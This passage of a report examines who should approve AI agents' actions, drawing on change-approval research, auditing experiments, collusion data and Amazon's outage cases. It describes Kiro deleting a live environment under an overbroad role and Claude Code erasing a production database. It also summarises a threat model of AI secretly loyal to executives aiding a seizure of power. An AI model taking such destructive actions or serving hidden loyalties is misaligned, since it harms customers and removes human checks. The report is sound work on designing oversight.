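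Firms sent the boards the most complex changes, so the higher failure rate doesn't show that the boards did harm. The approval rate is also ambiguous, because a team that expects hard questions may fix its proposal before the meeting, and the board then improves changes without rejecting any. The FCA still questioned how effective the boards were as a check, and suggested that many of them coordinate changes more than they judge them.

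The FCA also has some evidence on mixed pools. Firms with fewer incidents drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to understand what a change might affect. Firms at the regulator's workshops wanted experts to review changes from both technical and business perspectives. But the more successful firms also spent a larger share of their technology budgets on change and had less old technology, and either difference could explain their results.

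None of this settles whether security or operations staff should approve work they did not do. DORA objects to boards because people far removed from a change may not grasp its implications. That is a good reason not to ask the head of product to approve a network route, but it applies less to a security analyst who works with such routes every day. The analyst is outside the engineering team, as a board is, but understands a single network rule and can respond the same morning.

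DORA recommends building security controls into the systems developers use rather than having people check each change by hand. It also recommends flagging high-risk changes early for additional scrutiny. For agents, this suggests letting software block routes without an end date and asking the analyst only about cases a fixed rule can't settle. Review by a second engineer would be quicker, but that engineer may share the first one's blind spots.

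Later DORA work has concentrated on AI. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses and concludes that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) adds that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability. According to *DORA 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor Kodus, a 2026 DORA report considers when faster coding brings a return to the whole business. DORA's guidance on approvals still cites the 2019 findings, which predate agents that can produce dozens of requests in a morning.

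### Whether expert reviewers prevent defects

A company choosing between a quick peer and a scarce specialist needs to know how much expertise matters. McIntosh and colleagues studied code review records from three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. In 2014, they estimated that parts of a program had up to five additional defects after release if reviewers had participated little, and up to two if many changes had gone unreviewed. Their 2016 paper, *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices on software quality*, added reviewers' expertise and found that it was also significantly linked to later defects.

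In a 2015 study of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, Kononenko and colleagues found that reviewers' experience and workload were both associated with whether the changes they reviewed introduced bugs. This may be a reason to consider how many requests an approver handles each day as well as their qualifications.

In *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?* (2020), Krutauz and colleagues reanalysed the Qt data and applied the same method to Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review on defects varied greatly with the other variables in the model, and models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. Earlier defects, code size and code authorship had the strongest relationships with later defects.

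Further analysis suggested that the link between a lack of discussion and later defects was indirect. Changes that reviewers did not discuss tended to be in files that already had a history of defects, and such files go on to have more. The way reviews are assigned can also hide the benefit of expertise. If a project gives its most dangerous changes to its best reviewers, those reviewers may see as many later failures as a novice who handles only easy changes.

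An approval log has the same problem. If the budgeting company's analyst receives every request that looks suspicious, the analyst's approvals may go wrong more often than those of an engineer who sees only routine requests. The company could compare the two people fairly by giving both the same planted requests, or by assigning some requests at random.

### Double checks on a hospital ward

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works out the correct drug and dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "this should be five millilitres" while holding out the syringe.

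Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2021). Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Observers recorded each check as it happened. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

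| Check, where policy required one | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses almost always got a second person to check when the rules required it, but that person almost never checked independently. Where policy required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower when it was done than when it wasn't. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the result is compatible with either a useful benefit or none. Because almost all of the checks were primed rather than independent, the result provides very little evidence about independent checks.

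For the other 1,577 doses, double-checking was optional, and nurses chose to do it for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 doses, a statistically significant difference. A nurse who asks for help may have a particular doubt, and the colleague may then pay more attention than they would to a routine check. Careful nurses may also both ask for more checks and make fewer errors. The study can't separate these explanations, but approvers could also have the option of asking for a second check. An engineer who is unsure about a network route could ask an analyst to look at it, even if the rules require only one approval.

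The checks averaged 6.4 minutes each, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. A hospital could use some of that time for fewer but independent checks of the most dangerous drugs, though the study did not test whether this would prevent more errors.

Research from other hospitals does not resolve the question. In a 2020 systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues found 13 relevant studies, only three of good quality. One of the three found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third reported only how often staff followed the policy. Across all 13, staff carried out between 52% and 97% of the required checks. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, and none measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

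In experiments on sequential checking, people checked less when they could see a reliable partner's answer, which is a reason to expect more from independent checks. Separately from social loafing, priming can pass on a specific mistake. A nurse who hears "five millilitres" may measure the dose carefully without checking whether the prescription says 0.5.

An approval request can prime its reader in the same way. If the budgeting company's analyst receives the agent's summary, "routine supplier setup", with a note that operations has already approved it, the analyst learns what the agent and operations concluded before reading the network rule. Hiding the earlier approval is easier in software than at a bedside, but the company would also have to stop the launching engineer from messaging the analyst that the request is fine.

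## Experiments and fraud records on conflicts of interest and collusion

An approver who understands a request and reads it carefully may still approve a bad action because they gain from it. The most direct evidence on how to prevent this comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in India.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

In the state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly audit to the environmental regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its own audit firm, whose auditors visit three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's air and water. The rules let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000,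 so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Over two years, they compared 233 randomly chosen factories under it with 240 under the old one.

| | Normal arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
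| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | Random assignment |
| Payment | The factory pays a price it negotiates | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the normal arrangement, where auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, low enough to satisfy the regulator but not suspiciously low.

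The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, but the share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. Stricter approvers might similarly lead engineers to give their agents narrower tasks, but only if a refusal has consequences the engineers want to avoid.

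Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more pollution at factories under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. A company that doubts its approvers may gain more by changing who assigns and rewards them than by replacing them.

### What an approval pool can copy

A company could use software to assign each request to a random qualified approver, and keep the requester out of decisions about that approver's pay and promotion. It could also have someone re-examine a random fifth of decisions and count accuracy in the approver's appraisal. An approver who did one improper favour would have a 20% chance of having it re-examined, but one who did ten would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-examined.

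The 80% reduction in false reports can't be credited to any one of these measures. Duflo and colleagues introduced them together because they had too few factories to test each separately, and they argue that the measures depend on one another. Without repeat readings, auditors could collect the higher fee and still invent their figures. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still get more business. A company that re-examines decisions but lets requesters choose their approvers may therefore see little benefit.

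Reported pollution at factories under the new arrangement jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began. This is some separate evidence about the effect of paying for accuracy, but the payments began for every factory in that group at the same time, so something else that changed that year might explain the jump.

A second engineer can measure a pollutant again within days and compare the figures, but two security analysts may honestly disagree about whether a network route is too risky, so a disagreement doesn't show that the first analyst was corrupt. Re-examination also happens too late to recover customer records that a supplier has already received, so it can only discourage later bad approvals.

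Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if the engineers who repeat the readings start colluding with auditors. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. For complicated systems, a company could draw an approver at random each quarter instead of for each request, though the requester would then have more time to win the approver over.

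### When an honest person has a stake

Auditors who skipped the measurements presumably knew that their reports were false, but an approver with a stake may sincerely believe that a bad action is acceptable. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this with 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. They judged five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had.

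The auditors approved the company's accounts 29% of the time when they imagined working for the company, and 21% of the time when they imagined working for the investor. The difference is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 15 percentage points. When the auditors gave their own valuations, those who imagined working for the company were more favourable to it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

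The imaginary client could neither pay nor dismiss the auditors, so a real stake might influence them more. These auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

Half of the auditors decided what the right accounting treatment was before judging the company's version, and this made no detectable difference. Asking approvers to record an answer before they see a colleague's can stop them from copying, but it probably won't remove the influence of their own stake.

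In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues had volunteers advise the buyer or the seller of a company. The advisers gave a public valuation and then a private one, and earned extra money if the private one was close to impartial experts' valuation. Their private valuations still favoured the side they had advised, which suggests they believed their own biased figures. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction" and uses it to explain why professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict has compromised them.

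Paying for accuracy seems to have helped in Gujarat but didn't remove the bias in the laboratory. One explanation is that an auditor who invents readings can start measuring once paid to be accurate, while a person who believes a biased judgement doesn't know what to correct. A company can't easily tell which kind of approver it has, but assigning the request to someone with no stake in it works for both.

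### Whether disclosure is enough

The easiest response to a conflict of interest is to ask the approver to declare it, perhaps by ticking a box that reads "I work on this project". According to *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people who learn that an adviser has a conflict of interest generally don't discount the advice enough, and that the adviser may give more biased advice after disclosing the conflict. Their follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), examined two reasons why disclosure might increase bias. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or because they feel that the warning entitles them to push harder.

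Researchers have since disagreed about how general these problems are. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that in some experiments disclosure is less harmful when there is feedback, or when sanctions and social norms restrain the adviser. They argue that disclosure does best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain also co-wrote the 2005 paper, so he is partly defending his own findings.

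In Deck and Tracy's experiment, *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers with a reputation to protect advised clients on the value of jars of coins. They conclude that mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In Gujarat, competition made the problem worse because factories wanted lenient auditors. Competition helps only if the person choosing the adviser wants the truth, and a requester with a deadline may not want it.

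These experiments studied people who give advice, whereas an approver makes the decision. They apply more directly to an approver who has stepped aside but still explains the request to those who decide. At the budgeting company, the recused engineer might argue harder for the network route after disclosing an interest in the launch, and the approvers might not discount the argument enough. The company could ask the engineer to answer factual questions in writing, such as which customer fields the supplier needs, without making a recommendation. Someone else could check the answers against the supplier's documentation.

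Disclosure is still useful for identifying people with a stake in a request so that the software can keep them away from it. That requires the company to record who works on each project and who reports to whom.

### Six stakes and their remedies

Someone who approves an agent's actions can have several kinds of stake at once. The matches below follow from how each stake works, but nobody has tested them on people who approve agents' actions.

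| Stake | Direction of the pressure | Main remedy | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request comes from the approver's own project | Towards approval | Recusal | The decision loses the vote of the person who knows the project best |
| The approver shares the requester's deadline | Towards approval | Random assignment among qualified people on other projects | In a small company, everyone may share the deadline |
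| The approver reports to the requester | Towards approval | A separate reporting line | Both lines usually meet at the chief executive |
| The approver's bonus or shares depend on the launch | Usually towards approval | An outside approver | The outsider may depend on the company for fees |
| The approver gets credit for the agent's success | Towards approval | Recusal, plus an after-the-fact audit of the agent's actions | The people who built the agent know its faults best |
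| The approver fears blame | Towards approval if the blame is for delay, towards refusal if it is for harm | An after-the-fact audit of refusals as well as approvals | The company may not learn what a refusal cost |

A separate reporting line can help even within one employer. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang in which two teams at a credit rating agency judged the same kind of complex debt. The internal surveillance team's judgements were more accurate than those of the business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the two sets of judgements predicted later downgrades. Other differences between the teams may explain part of the gap.

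An employee with shares gains from a successful launch but, unlike one with only a launch bonus, also loses if a leak damages the company, so they have some reason to be careful. Shares distort judgement most when the harm falls on people outside the company. If the budgeting company's customers lose their privacy but its share price barely moves, every shareholder in the pool has the same reason to approve, and recusing them all would leave nobody to decide.

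Fear of blame can make refusal as self-serving as approval. Let L be the loss from letting a bad action through and G the gain from letting a sound one through. An approver who weighs both correctly should approve when the chance that the action is bad is below:

G ÷ (G + L)

If L is 99 times G, the company should approve requests with less than a 1% chance of being bad. If the launching engineer feels the full gain but only a tenth of the loss, because other people would handle the leak, the engineer will approve requests with up to about a 9% chance of being bad. A security analyst who feels the full loss but only a tenth of the gain will refuse anything above about 0.1%. The two can therefore disagree about a request even if both read the evidence correctly.

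The analyst's refusals might look prudent in the log, but to check, the company would have to re-examine a random sample of refused requests and count the sound requests against the analyst, as it counts bad approvals against the engineer. If it audits only approvals, everyone in the pool of approvers will learn to refuse requests.

### How often people commit fraud together

Two people who plan a fraud together can defeat a rule that requires two signatures. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers.

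| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Other employees made up 48% of the accomplices, vendors 29% and customers 11%. A vendor would not be in the approval pool. If the texting supplier were secretly paying the launching engineer, any honest approver could stop the network route, but only by noticing something wrong with the request itself.

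These figures cover only detected frauds. ACFE also asked each investigator for the largest case they had worked on in a period of under two years, so small frauds are probably underrepresented. The true share of joint frauds could be higher than 49% if accomplices hide a fraud better than one person can, or lower if each extra accomplice makes detection more likely.

The figures also don't show that controls against lone fraudsters fail. If a company requires two people for every payment, fewer people will manage to steal alone, so a larger share of the remaining frauds will involve accomplices. ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls together. Larger thefts may also need more people, or investigators may look harder for accomplices when more money is missing.

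### Choosing an accomplice or drawing one at random

Suppose two of the 20 people in an approval pool are colluding, and one of them makes a request. Nobody may approve their own request, so 19 possible approvers remain. If the requester can choose the approver, they will choose their accomplice. If software picks one of the 19 at random, the chance of getting the accomplice is 1 in 19, or about 5%.

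As in earlier examples, we assume in the table that each honest approver independently misses 20% of bad actions. We also assume that the accomplice approves everything the requester wants.

| Rule | Chance that the bad action goes through |
|---|---|
| The requester chooses one approver | 100% |
| Software draws one approver at random | 24% |
| The requester chooses two approvers | 20% |
| Software draws two approvers at random | 6% |

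When an action needs one approver, assigning that person at random removes most of the danger from collusion, and most of the remaining danger comes from honest error. When it needs two, a requester who picks the approvers can't fill both places with accomplices, but can still choose one accomplice and the colleague who reads least carefully.

The 1 in 19 chance holds only if the requester gets a single draw. A requester who could keep withdrawing and resubmitting the request would draw the accomplice within five attempts about 24% of the time. The software should therefore keep the first approver it draws, even if the agent rewords the request.

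Random assignment also protects less when few approvers are qualified or available. If only four members of the pool understand network rules, and one of them is the accomplice, the chance of the accomplice being assigned rises to 1 in 4. If the requester waits for a night when only three approvers are on call, including the accomplice, the chance is 1 in 3. The rotation of duties that NIST suggests has a similar weakness if the requester can see the calendar and wait for the accomplice's turn.

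The company could require a second approver from another department, who might not understand the network rule but could ask why the request arrived at midnight.

### When the requester runs the company

Random assignment works only if the other 18 people are free to refuse, and they may not be if the requester is the chief executive. The executive's wish then influences every approver at once, like the misleading summary in the theory section. If there is a 50% chance that nobody will dare to refuse, at least half of the executive's bad requests will go through, however many employees must approve them.

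In ACFE's cases, frauds by owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $52,000 for ordinary employees. Employers dismissed 52% of the owners and executives, compared with 75% of the employees, and did not punish 12% of the owners and executives, compared with 2% of the employees. Part of the difference in losses must come from executives' access to larger sums, and an owner may have no superior who could dismiss them. But a subordinate thinking of refusing the boss has reason to doubt that the boss will face any consequences.

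*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, examines an extreme version of this problem. It argues that a small group could use very advanced AI to seize control of a country, and that senior executives at AI companies are among the most dangerous insiders. An executive might demand access to a model without safeguards against harmful requests, or have a model trained to secretly serve them. The report therefore calls for security that holds against even the most senior people in the company.

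One proposal would require several people's permission for access to a model without safeguards, put different teams in control of different stages of development, and have more than one person review all the code. Human teams would stay in charge of each stage even after AI could do all the work. Leaders have always depended on people who might refuse orders, and an AI workforce loyal to one person would end that dependence. A company that let its chief executive replace human approvers with agents the executive controls would remove the same check on a smaller scale.

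Davidson and colleagues accept that there is a real risk of a leader abolishing the safeguards first. They reply that some protections, such as government oversight, are beyond one leader's control, and that a leader who never sees an easy opportunity may never try. An ordinary company could apply this reasoning by treating any change to its approval rules as a high-risk action that needs the board's consent. Otherwise, the chief executive could appoint ten loyal people to the 19 places, and random assignment would pick one of them more than half the time.

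The safeguards also slow the work, and the logs could become evidence against the company in court. The paper notes that two people could still conspire to write and approve harmful code. It makes no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power, and its scenarios need AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025. It argues for what a company should guard against, but offers no evidence of how often executives misuse agents. Ordinary approval pools are vulnerable even without those scenarios, because a head of product who can block an analyst's promotion already has some power over the analyst's answer.

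Hiding the requester's name from approvers might help in a large company. Approvers still need to see the instructions the requester gave the agent, and in a small company those would often reveal who wrote them.

An outside approver doesn't need a promotion from the chief executive, but may want to be hired again. If the chief executive chooses and pays the outsider, the company repeats the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. In aviation, by contrast, Boeing's own engineers approve some of its work on the regulator's behalf, so they depend on the company they are judging. For the few actions that justify an outsider, the board could pay a fixed fee, draw the approver at random from several qualified firms, and have another firm re-examine a sample of the decisions.

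## Case reports from companies that run AI agents

Amazon builds AI agents, sells them to other companies and lets its own engineers use them on live systems. The employees who approve the agents' actions therefore have an employer that gains when customers trust the agents. Between December 2025 and March 2026, outages at Amazon set off two public arguments about who had approved what. Newspapers relied on internal documents and unnamed employees, and Amazon responded with short statements that included no logs.

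### An agent with its operator's rights

In mid-December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had a 13-hour outage in mainland China. It affected Cost Explorer, a service that customers use to track their cloud spending. The outage came after an engineer used Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer and gave it the same permissions. Such changes would normally have required a second person's approval, but this time the engineer didn't need it. This account comes from The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises a Financial Times report based on interviews with four people familiar with the matter.

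Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of access rights that a person or program can take on). It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that no customer contacted it about the outage. An AWS spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

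The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not dispute that the second approval was missing, and it has since made peer review mandatory for production access (access to live systems). The accounts differ on which missing safeguard counts as the cause. Either a narrower role or a less drastic choice by the agent would have prevented the outage. A second person might have too, if they had understood what Kiro was about to delete.

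Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But an agent chooses its own method, whereas a conventional script deletes only what somebody wrote it to delete, so anyone who gives an agent a broad role risks it taking any action the role allows. People also have permissions they rarely use. An operations engineer at the budgeting company may be able to delete the live database because somebody has to be able to in an emergency, and colleagues trust that engineer to know when. If the engineer launches an agent to clear out old test data, the agent gets that permission without the engineer's judgement. IMDA limits an agent's permissions to those of the person who authorised it, but the December outage is a reason to set them well below that limit for deletions.

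Nobody has said publicly whether the engineer approved the deletion. AWS says that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, but that users can configure which actions it may take. The engineer may have read a prompt and agreed, or may already have set Kiro to act without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody saw a prompt, although the employee was describing two outages together. If the engineer approved the deletion, a second approver could have caught the mistake. If no prompt appeared, the company has to decide who may turn prompts off before it decides who should approve actions.

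Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes a similar loss on a much smaller scale. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation treated the live system as a duplicate that was safe to delete, and erased a database holding years of course data. AWS support helped him restore it. Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent both make and carry out the changes, which he said removed checks that should have stopped the deletion.

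A second approver might not have saved Grigorev's database, because a request to clean up duplicates looks routine. The approver would have needed to see which system the agent was about to delete and know that it was the live one.

### Approving access and approving actions

The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the new review covers access by an agent. Approving access also differs from approving an action. Companies can approve an agent's work at several levels, and at each level there is something the approver can't yet see.

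| What someone approves | Example at Amazon | What the approver can't yet see |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an agent for a kind of work | Letting engineers use Kiro on Amazon's own systems | Which systems and tasks people will use it for |
| Access to a live system | Peer review for production access | Which actions the agent will choose |
| A change to a program | The two reviewers that the press reported in March 2026 | How the change will behave once it is live |
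| One action | Kiro's default prompt | Side effects that the prompt leaves out |

Amazon's remedy of having a colleague review access addresses the cause that Amazon identified. A reviewer might have prevented the December outage by noticing that the role was too broad. But someone who approves access in advance can't judge a deletion that the agent proposes later. If the agent's choice to delete was also a cause, as the Financial Times's sources imply, Amazon also needs someone to approve each deletion, or it needs to give agents a role without permission to delete live environments.

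The right approver differs between these levels. A security analyst can judge whether a role is too broad without knowing much about the day's task, and usually has time to do so carefully because roles change less often than tasks. Somebody who runs an environment should decide whether to delete it on a given day. The decision to let agents work on live systems at all exposes customers to new risks and can take weeks, so a company has time to involve people from outside engineering, including somebody who can speak for the customers.

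An approver doesn't need permission to carry out the action. AWS describes a setup for its customers in which the approval application holds the credentials that restart the agent's paused work, and the reviewer only records a decision in the application. A company that does this can let a lawyer or a security analyst approve actions without giving them permissions on the live system that an agent they launched later might inherit.

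### Two reported rules and one denial

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One of them kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's underlying technology, devoted a weekly operations meeting to the failures. Attendance is normally optional, but he made it compulsory, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*.

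The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Business Insider reported a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 systems that directly affect customers. According to a summary of that story by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, engineers must have two people review their work before making a change, document the change in an internal approval tool and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules.

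Amazon says it did not introduce new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. That contradicts the senior sign-off rule but is compatible with the 90-day reset, which as reported applies to changes on critical systems whether or not anyone used AI. Amazon also told the trade magazine Canadian Occupational Safety, in *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. That denial is compatible with a rule that covers some of those changes, but the one in Rogelberg (2026), *‘Proceed with caution’*, is not. One explanation is that Treadwell's email described a plan that Amazon later narrowed or dropped, but neither side has said so.

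| | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | An engineer was using Kiro when Cost Explorer failed; AWS then made peer review mandatory for production access | Several outages hit the retail site; an AI tool was involved in at least one |
| Disputed | Whether the agent's choice was a cause; whether AWS had a second outage involving AI | Whether AI-assisted changes were part of a pattern; whether junior engineers need senior sign-off |
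| Unknown | Whether the engineer approved the deletion; who counts as a peer | Whether either reviewer must come from outside engineering; whether outages fell during the 90 days |

### Changes that never reached an approver

NDTV gives figures for two of the March outages, again from Business Insider's account of internal documents. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Amazon's coding assistant, Q, contributed to the failure. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change to production without the formal documentation and approval process.

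If those figures are right, 98% of the lost orders came from a change that skipped approval. Choosing better approvers could not have prevented those losses, because nobody consulted the approvers. A company can stop changes from skipping approval by having its software block any change to a critical system until an approval is recorded. It would also need an emergency route, since engineers sometimes have to repair a broken site at once. Somebody should review every use of that route the next day.

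Amazon says that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. By this account, a rule for AI-written code would not have covered any of these outages. A rule for AI-assisted changes might have covered the wiki incident, but only if the engineer had disclosed asking an AI for advice. Engineers have a reason not to disclose this if they would then have to wait for a senior colleague's approval.

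The 90-day rule avoids this problem because it depends on which system the engineer is changing, which the company can look up without relying on anyone's account of where an idea came from. The same approach works for agents. At the budgeting company, copying customer records to a supplier is equally dangerous whether an agent proposes it, an engineer does it on an agent's advice, or an engineer thinks of it alone.

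### Seniority in place of expertise

A senior engineer might well have remembered that the team had abandoned the procedure on the wiki page, and so caught the mistake. David Loker, a vice president at the code review company CodeRabbit, gave Nolan another example, in which an AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's systems. The code could have passed a quick review, and would have crashed the live database. A reviewer needs to know that database to see the problem, and people who have worked at a company for years often have that kind of knowledge.

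A senior engineer who has spent ten years on payments may know less about delivery times than a junior engineer who joined the delivery team last spring. A company could instead choose approvers from the people who maintain the affected system. Rank appeals to rule-makers partly because it is already in the staff records, while knowledge of a particular system usually isn't. Rank is also a better guide to authority, since a junior engineer may hesitate to refuse a senior colleague's change even when they know the system better.

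The reported rule would also have missed many of the changes it was meant to control, because senior engineers' own AI-assisted changes would have needed no extra sign-off. A July 2025 survey by the internet company Fastly, which Nolan cites, found that senior engineers ship far more AI-generated code than junior ones. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* notes that Amazon has always had standard code reviews, so senior engineers' changes would still have had some check.

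Senior engineers also have less time to spare. In the Fastly survey, nearly 30% of them said fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved, compared with 17% of junior developers. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and Techzine reports that several engineers told the Financial Times the cuts had left them with more urgent incidents to handle each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruptions. An unnamed Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". One engineer's impression can't establish how common this is, but it is consistent with the drop in written review comments at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

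Two reviewers would not necessarily be better than one senior engineer. The reports mention no requirement that either reviewer come from operations or security. If the author and both reviewers consult the same outdated wiki, it can mislead all three, whereas an operations engineer might check the live settings.

### When the seller judges its own tool

Amazon had to decide how far its own products had contributed to its outages. GeekWire, a technology news site, notes that Amazon also sells AI agents to AWS customers, which makes stories of AI-caused outages especially unwelcome. An internal document for the March meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

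The deletion may have been an honest correction. If only one recent incident involved AI, as Amazon says, the first draft overstated the pattern. But a company protecting a product would make the same edit, so we can't tell from the deletion alone which happened. CNBC, cited by Roytburg, reported that Treadwell still acknowledged in his own note that Amazon had not fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI.

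Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of defending its AI tools at its engineers' expense. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, says that AWS normally takes responsibility for its failures and does it well. He can't recall AWS demanding, before these two episodes, that the newspaper correct its coverage of a routine outage. This contrast is some evidence that Amazon has a stake in defending its AI tools, but it is weak evidence because reporters seldom blame a routine outage on a product that Amazon sells, so the company would usually have less to contest.

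Amazon's staff knew things that outsiders got wrong or couldn't check. The Financial Times reported two AWS outages involving AI tools, and Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. That distinction matters to AWS's customers, but someone who read only the first denial could easily have concluded that there was no second event.

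The newspaper's sources were insiders too. Employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs while managers promote AI may be quick to blame the AI. Because their interests conflict with the company's, the points on which both sides agree are more believable than either account alone.

Individual approvers at Amazon may also have a stake in approving actions. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a published memo to the company's software engineers, acknowledges that Amazon has in some cases measured AI tool adoption, the amount of text those tools process, and the number of code changes and reviews. The memo calls these measures deeply flawed and warns that treating them as targets could increase costs and complexity. But it also says they correlate well with the results that matter, and urges engineers to bring AI into their daily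 work as soon as possible.

An engineer whose manager counts reviews gains by approving quickly, and refusing an agent's work may make the whole team look slow if the manager counts adoption. The memo does not say that Amazon rewards approvers this way. A company that uses such measures could exclude approvals from them.

Anthropic's reviewers face a similar conflict. The company told Fortune that AI now generates 70% to 90% of its code, according to Nolan. Anthropic sells the coding agent, so an engineer who often rejects the agent's work is also finding fault with the company's product. That engineer may understand the agent's weaknesses better than almost anyone outside the company, and finding them early helps improve the product. To test whether the commercial stake makes reviewers more lenient or more demanding, a company could plant the same flaws in code labelled as human-written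 and code labelled as the agent's.

### Responsibility in place of repeated approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that people who are repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions start well but are soon "doing a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that he compared them to emergency room staff who hear many false alarms and eventually miss a real one. Brandwine gave no measurements, but the fall in refusals during Anthropic's test is consistent with his view. If approval requests are rare, his view is also compatible with AWS's advice to customers to have people approve critical actions.

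Amazon instead holds the person who deployed an agent responsible for everything it does, even when nobody approved the individual steps. Every agent has its own identity, so the log records that the agent acted on that person's behalf, not that the person did. In December, according to the Financial Times, AWS had treated the agent as an extension of its operator. Separate identities also give a company the record it needs to stop people from approving the actions of agents they launched.

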